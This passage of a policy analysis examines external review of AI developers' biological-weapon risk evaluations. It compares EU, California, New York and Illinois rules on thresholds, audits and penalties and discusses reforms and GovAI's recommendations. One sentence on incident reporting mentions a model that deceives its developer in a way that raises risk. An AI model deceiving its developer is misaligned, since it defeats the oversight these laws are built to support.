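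The industry would still supply the money, so the fund's rules would matter. The Frontier Model Forum had a seat on the advisory board of the trial it helped pay for, but a common fund could keep the companies off its board. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked its reviews could stop paying.

Someone other than the developer could also assign the reviewer, as the researchers did with the auditors in Gujarat. The Trust's power of approval is a weak version of this, because the policy lets the Trust reject the reviewer Anthropic proposes but not choose one. Assignment would stop a company from looking for a lenient reviewer. It would work best with pooled funding, because a reviewer the company pays has a reason to please it.

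Reformers could also make "external review" more specific by defining levels of access. At the lowest level, a reviewer would use the public model. Higher levels would add the model without filters, then the private test results and participants' answers, and finally internal systems and the staff who run them. A system card could state which level each reviewer had. Readers would then know, for example, that METR had seen the survey questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

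These levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief test of its public model as a full review, but they would not make reviewers more honest. They would be the easiest of the three reforms to introduce, because a developer could start with its next system card. Assigning reviewers would probably do more to reduce bias, but only if the reviewers also had a high level of access, since an impartial reviewer who sees only what the company has selected can still reach the wrong conclusion.

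Companies can object that all this would cost too much. For the largest developers, money is not a serious obstacle. If a review programme cost an invented $50 million a year, Anthropic could pay for all of it with about six and a half hours of its third-quarter revenue:

$50 million ÷ $184 million a day × 24 hours = 6.5 hours

The more serious drawback is that a 30-day review before every release would delay models that add little risk. Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad group of models, and that the rules should spare small developers unnecessary work. Reviewers could then focus on models clearly stronger than any they have already examined.

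Secrecy is a stronger reason to limit what outside reviewers see in biology than in most fields. A full set of test answers might help an attacker, and each additional reader could leak it. But Anthropic's policy already allows it to withhold material from a formal reviewer only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. To reduce the risk of leaks, reviewers could also read the most hazardous material on the company's premises and take no copies.

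The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve. In defining CB-2, Anthropic assumes that perhaps only hundreds of people have the skills a model would have to replace, and those people are among the best judges of whether it has done so. Many have other jobs, some would not want to work on weapons, and others already advise a developer. If only three organisations can review a biological case and all three have built tests for the company, choosing one at random adds very little independence.

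A common fund could pay more scientists to learn this work, although training them would take years. Until then, statisticians could check sample sizes and survey wording while the few specialists concentrate on the answers that only they can judge. Most of METR's criticisms were of the kind that statisticians could make without knowing any virology.

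## What does the law require?

Most outside reviews still happen only if the developer agrees. The European Union and California already require some of this work, and New York and Illinois soon will.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
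| Must the company test for biological risk? | Yes | It must assess the risk, by methods it chooses | As in California | As in California |
| Who sets the threshold? | The company, though the AI Office can challenge it | The company | The company | The company |
| Who sees the evidence? | The AI Office gets the full framework and a report on each model; the public may get summaries | The public gets summaries; the state also gets summaries on internal use | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
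| Must an outsider check it? | Usually, for companies that signed the Code of Practice | No | No | Yes, every year, but only for compliance |
| What is the maximum penalty? | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally means any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must meet the same duties another way, and the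 European Commission uses the Code to help judge whether it has, according to GovAI.

Companies that signed must examine four kinds of risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They choose their own risk tiers, but these must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can do. By the time they release the model, they normally have to send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the company explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion.

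Outsiders could not learn from the 2025 system cards what conditions would have changed the companies' conclusions, but the AI Office should now be able to. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it records these conditions for its models. But the Code only requires companies to publish summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk, so the public may still not learn what the conditions are.

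The Code also requires testing by qualified outside evaluators. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Both exceptions could matter a lot in biology, because Anthropic already justifies some releases by comparing the new model with an older one, and very few people are qualified to judge whether a model could help someone build a novel biological weapon.

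The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

### California

California's governor signed SB 53 in 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The main duties in SB 53 fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how they "approach" ten subjects, including how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities. The law does not specify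 a test, a score or a minimum level of protection.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one way this could happen.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This exclusion resembles the internet-only baseline in an uplift trial. A developer can't dismiss a dangerous answer just because a rival's chatbot, or its own model from last year, would have given the same one. The baseline therefore doesn't rise with each new model, at least for information. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to a model that corrects a novice's mistakes, since each correction may be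 in a textbook.

A large developer also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. This would make some of the delays of 2025 illegal for models covered by the law. Google called its early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but under SB 53, making a model available to others counts as deploying it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company still doesn't have to publish anything about its biological tests if the model falls below the computing limit.

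State officials automatically see little more than the public does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but they don't have to send the full results of their biological tests. A company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it has to explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

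California added two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. A pre-signature version of AB 1405, summarised by CalMatters, would let a state agency investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

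Neither law appears to require a developer to hire an auditor. MLex (2026) describes the laws as a first step towards audit requirements. They could still be useful before then, because a register of auditors would make it easier to find out who an auditor is and what standards it has to meet.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law was originally stronger. The June 2025 version of the bill would have barred developers from releasing models that they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Legislators then replaced most of the text with California's.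 They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The final version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the ban. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects as in California, and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The most important difference may be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. For example, the office could ask every developer to report uplift in the same way without waiting for a new law.

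Illinois adds a compulsory audit, the first in any state, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

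The auditor has better terms than most voluntary reviewers, but its job is narrow. It checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure this. It does not have to judge whether the company's threshold for biological weapons is sensible, or whether a model has stayed below it. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

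The assessment of internal controls may turn out to be the most valuable part. Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months. An auditor might have found the gap by asking for proof that the filters ran everywhere, but not by reading the written policy alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. A developer can comply with the bill by following a federal standard instead, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. California and New York allow this kind of substitution only for incident reports, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

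### Voluntary measures from the White House

The federal government has no equivalent of these state laws. A 2026 executive order provides for government inspections of advanced models, but only if companies volunteer them. In autumn 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls over biosecurity and other risks, with an outside auditor and board oversight.

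The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, objects that the accord leaves companies largely free to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. An outside auditor could help a board find out whether staff are following the company's rules, but under the accord it is still mostly the company that decides what those rules are.

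### Enforcing rules that a company wrote itself

All three state laws let the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that were voluntary until 2026. But a company can avoid a violation by changing its framework first.

Suppose a company's framework requires stronger protections for any model that "significantly helps" skilled teams create a novel biological weapon. Its tests show that a new model does this. On 8 June the company changes the wording to "replaces a leading specialist", which the model cannot do, and on 10 June it releases the model with its ordinary protections.

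In California, the company has to publish a summary of its assessment by 10 June, and it can truthfully write that the model is below the threshold. It has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and a justification. Customers could therefore be using the model for four weeks before the public sees the new wording. The law sets no standard for the justification, and no official has to approve it.

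The state could still act if the company had ignored its own procedure for revising the framework. It could also argue that the summary was misleading because it hid the change. That case would be hard to win because the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The best evidence would probably come from an employee who had seen why the company changed the wording, and California gives some legal protection to staff who report such things. An Illinois auditor would arrive months later and might find that the company had fully complied with its new framework.

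The EU's rules constrain this company more tightly. The AI Act itself requires it to assess and reduce serious risks, so it can't remove that duty by rewording a threshold. If it signed the Code, it must give the AI Office the revised framework within five business days and explain the change. The Office would also have the report on the new model, so it could compare the old wording, the new wording and the test results. If the Office thought the model was too dangerous, it could demand stronger protections or restrict sales.

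The company does not need the AI Office's approval before making the change. The Office would also have to show that the risk was unacceptable, with no public threshold to cite, and the company would have its own specialists ready to disagree. The EU's advantage is that a regulator can assess the danger itself as well as whether the company kept its word.

A company can also put its strictest promises in a document the law does not cover. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is its official framework under SB 53 and summarises the separate framework it keeps under the EU Code. It describes its older Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. The two documents define the biological thresholds almost identically. But if OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, California might not be able to treat this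 as a breach of the framework it enforces. A false statement about keeping the promise could still be illegal.

This arrangement is legal, and SB 53 gives companies a reason to adopt it. The law punishes a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so lawyers can reduce the risk of a fine by keeping the enforceable version modest.

### How much do the penalties matter?

The American fines are tiny for the largest developers. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $184 million a day, the maximum for a first violation equals:

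$1 million ÷ $184 million × 24 hours × 60 minutes = about 8 minutes of revenue

The EU's maximum could be about two thousand times as high. If a company earned that much every quarter for a year, 3% of its revenue would be:

3% × 4 × $16.96 billion = about $2 billion

The EU bases the limit on the previous year's revenue, so Anthropic could not have faced a fine that large in 2026. But a percentage limit, unlike a fixed one, rises with the company's revenue. Anthropic proposed in June that American penalties rise with a developer's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

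A small fine can still hurt a company if it comes with a public finding that the company misled people about biological weapons. Customers might leave, and investors in a listed company could sue. This deterrent works only if the authorities discover the violation and are willing to bring a case.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that any authority had penalised a company under these laws over its biological evaluations. This is weak evidence of whether companies were complying, because the EU had held its enforcement powers for only four months and most of the duties in New York and Illinois had not begun.

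Some serious failures also fall outside the incident-reporting rules. Under the three state laws, an incident generally must involve actual death, injury or other catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk. Anthropic would not have had to report its missing filters as a critical safety incident, because nobody is known to have used the gap to cause harm. The gap lasted until April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect, so California could in principle have asked whether Anthropic was complying with its framework. Anthropic's mistaken risk rating in February would probably not count as a false statement, because the company seems to have believed it.

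Smaller developers are exempt from most of these duties. In California, a company with less than $500 million in revenue can release the weights of a powerful model without publishing a framework, even though nobody can filter the model once people have downloaded it. Legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that more legislation might then be needed.

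### GovAI's recommendations for Europe

GovAI thinks the EU's rules leave developers too much discretion over how they test for biological risk and what they tell the AI Office. It made nine recommendations in October 2026 and prioritized five.

Companies should evaluate trusted-access deployments, in which approved users get a model with fewer restrictions. They have mostly tested the version that ordinary customers use. Those tests cannot show what a thief could do with an account for a less restricted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6. An assessment of trusted access would have to cover what information the model can provide, how the company vets people, and what happens when an account is stolen.

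GovAI also wants a standard format for reporting uplift. One company can report average scores on a written plan and another the number of people who succeeded in the laboratory, so the AI Office can't compare the results directly. In a useful format, companies would state what people attempted, what the comparison group could use, how many people took part and how uncertain the result was. The Office could then see which results it can compare, though a written plan still wouldn't be equivalent to laboratory work.

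Another priority is to specify the responses that each threshold triggers. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, describes three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ability, then commits the company to safeguards tailored to the model and its release. The tiers alone don't show which safeguards a third-tier model would get. If the framework named them in advance, the AI Office could check whether they were in place.

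This recommendation might also give companies a stronger reason to move a threshold, because they would know exactly what they would have to pay for after crossing it. Named responses would therefore work best alongside a rule on when a reworded threshold takes effect.

The other two priorities are reports on how well safeguards resist misuse, and procedures for monitoring models after release and reporting worrying biological findings. These procedures could cover a failure like Anthropic's missing filters, where the company found a serious weakness but knew of no victims. GovAI's proposals have no legal force, and some would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

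### Who should set the thresholds?

The best argument for leaving thresholds to companies is that legislators would probably choose bad ones. If a 2024 law had defined danger by a score on LAB-Bench, it would have been out of date by June 2025, when the test was largely saturated. New York's legislature passed its law that month, and the final version takes effect a year and a half later. But a company can replace a useless test in a few weeks, and its staff know more than officials about what a new model can do.

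A regulator with the power to set thresholds could also abuse that power, for instance by blocking a company that had annoyed the government. Anthropic takes this risk seriously in its June proposals. It wants a way to block or deter dangerous models, and writes that "Self-assessment is not enough." But under one of the options it offers, the agency could act only on specific grounds, not on its own view of the risk. These grounds include a missing evaluation, or a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

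This would move part of the decision from the company to the evaluator. Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, to stop companies from looking for a lenient evaluator. Evaluators would still have to decide what "significant" means, so two of them might reach different verdicts on the same model.

A public threshold would apply to every large developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite their rivals' behaviour as a reason to keep their own promises flexible. That reason is much weaker if the law holds the rivals to the same threshold, at least within the countries that enforce it.

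Panjabi gives another reason, based on his time at the White House. In 2023 the H5N1 flu virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and officials had to decide whether to alert the president. They had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would be the warning sign. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases, and held off. He wants similar triggers for AI, each paired with an action. One would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used AI to solve laboratory problems that once required an expert's judgement.

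The comparison makes a persuasive case for setting a threshold in advance, because people judge evidence better if they have already agreed on what would alarm them. It is less helpful about measurement, because hospitals count flu cases routinely, while finding out how much an AI model helps a novice can take 153 people and eight weeks in a laboratory. A public threshold for AI would need public money for trials, or officials would end up relying on the companies' results again.

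Such a threshold would be easier to write for known weapons than for novel ones. For known weapons, researchers have already run trials with novices, so a regulator could choose an outcome, a baseline and a level of uplift, then review all three every year. For novel weapons, the regulator would depend on the same few specialists the companies consult, and a precise number would imply more certainty than anyone has.

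Regulators could deal with the company in the example above without setting a numerical threshold themselves. They could require it to publish any change to the wording of its thresholds before relying on that change, and to apply both the old and new wording to any model it had already tested. New York's office might be able to impose the second requirement through its power over reporting. The company could still improve its thresholds as the science changed, but everyone would know whether a model had passed only because of the new wording.
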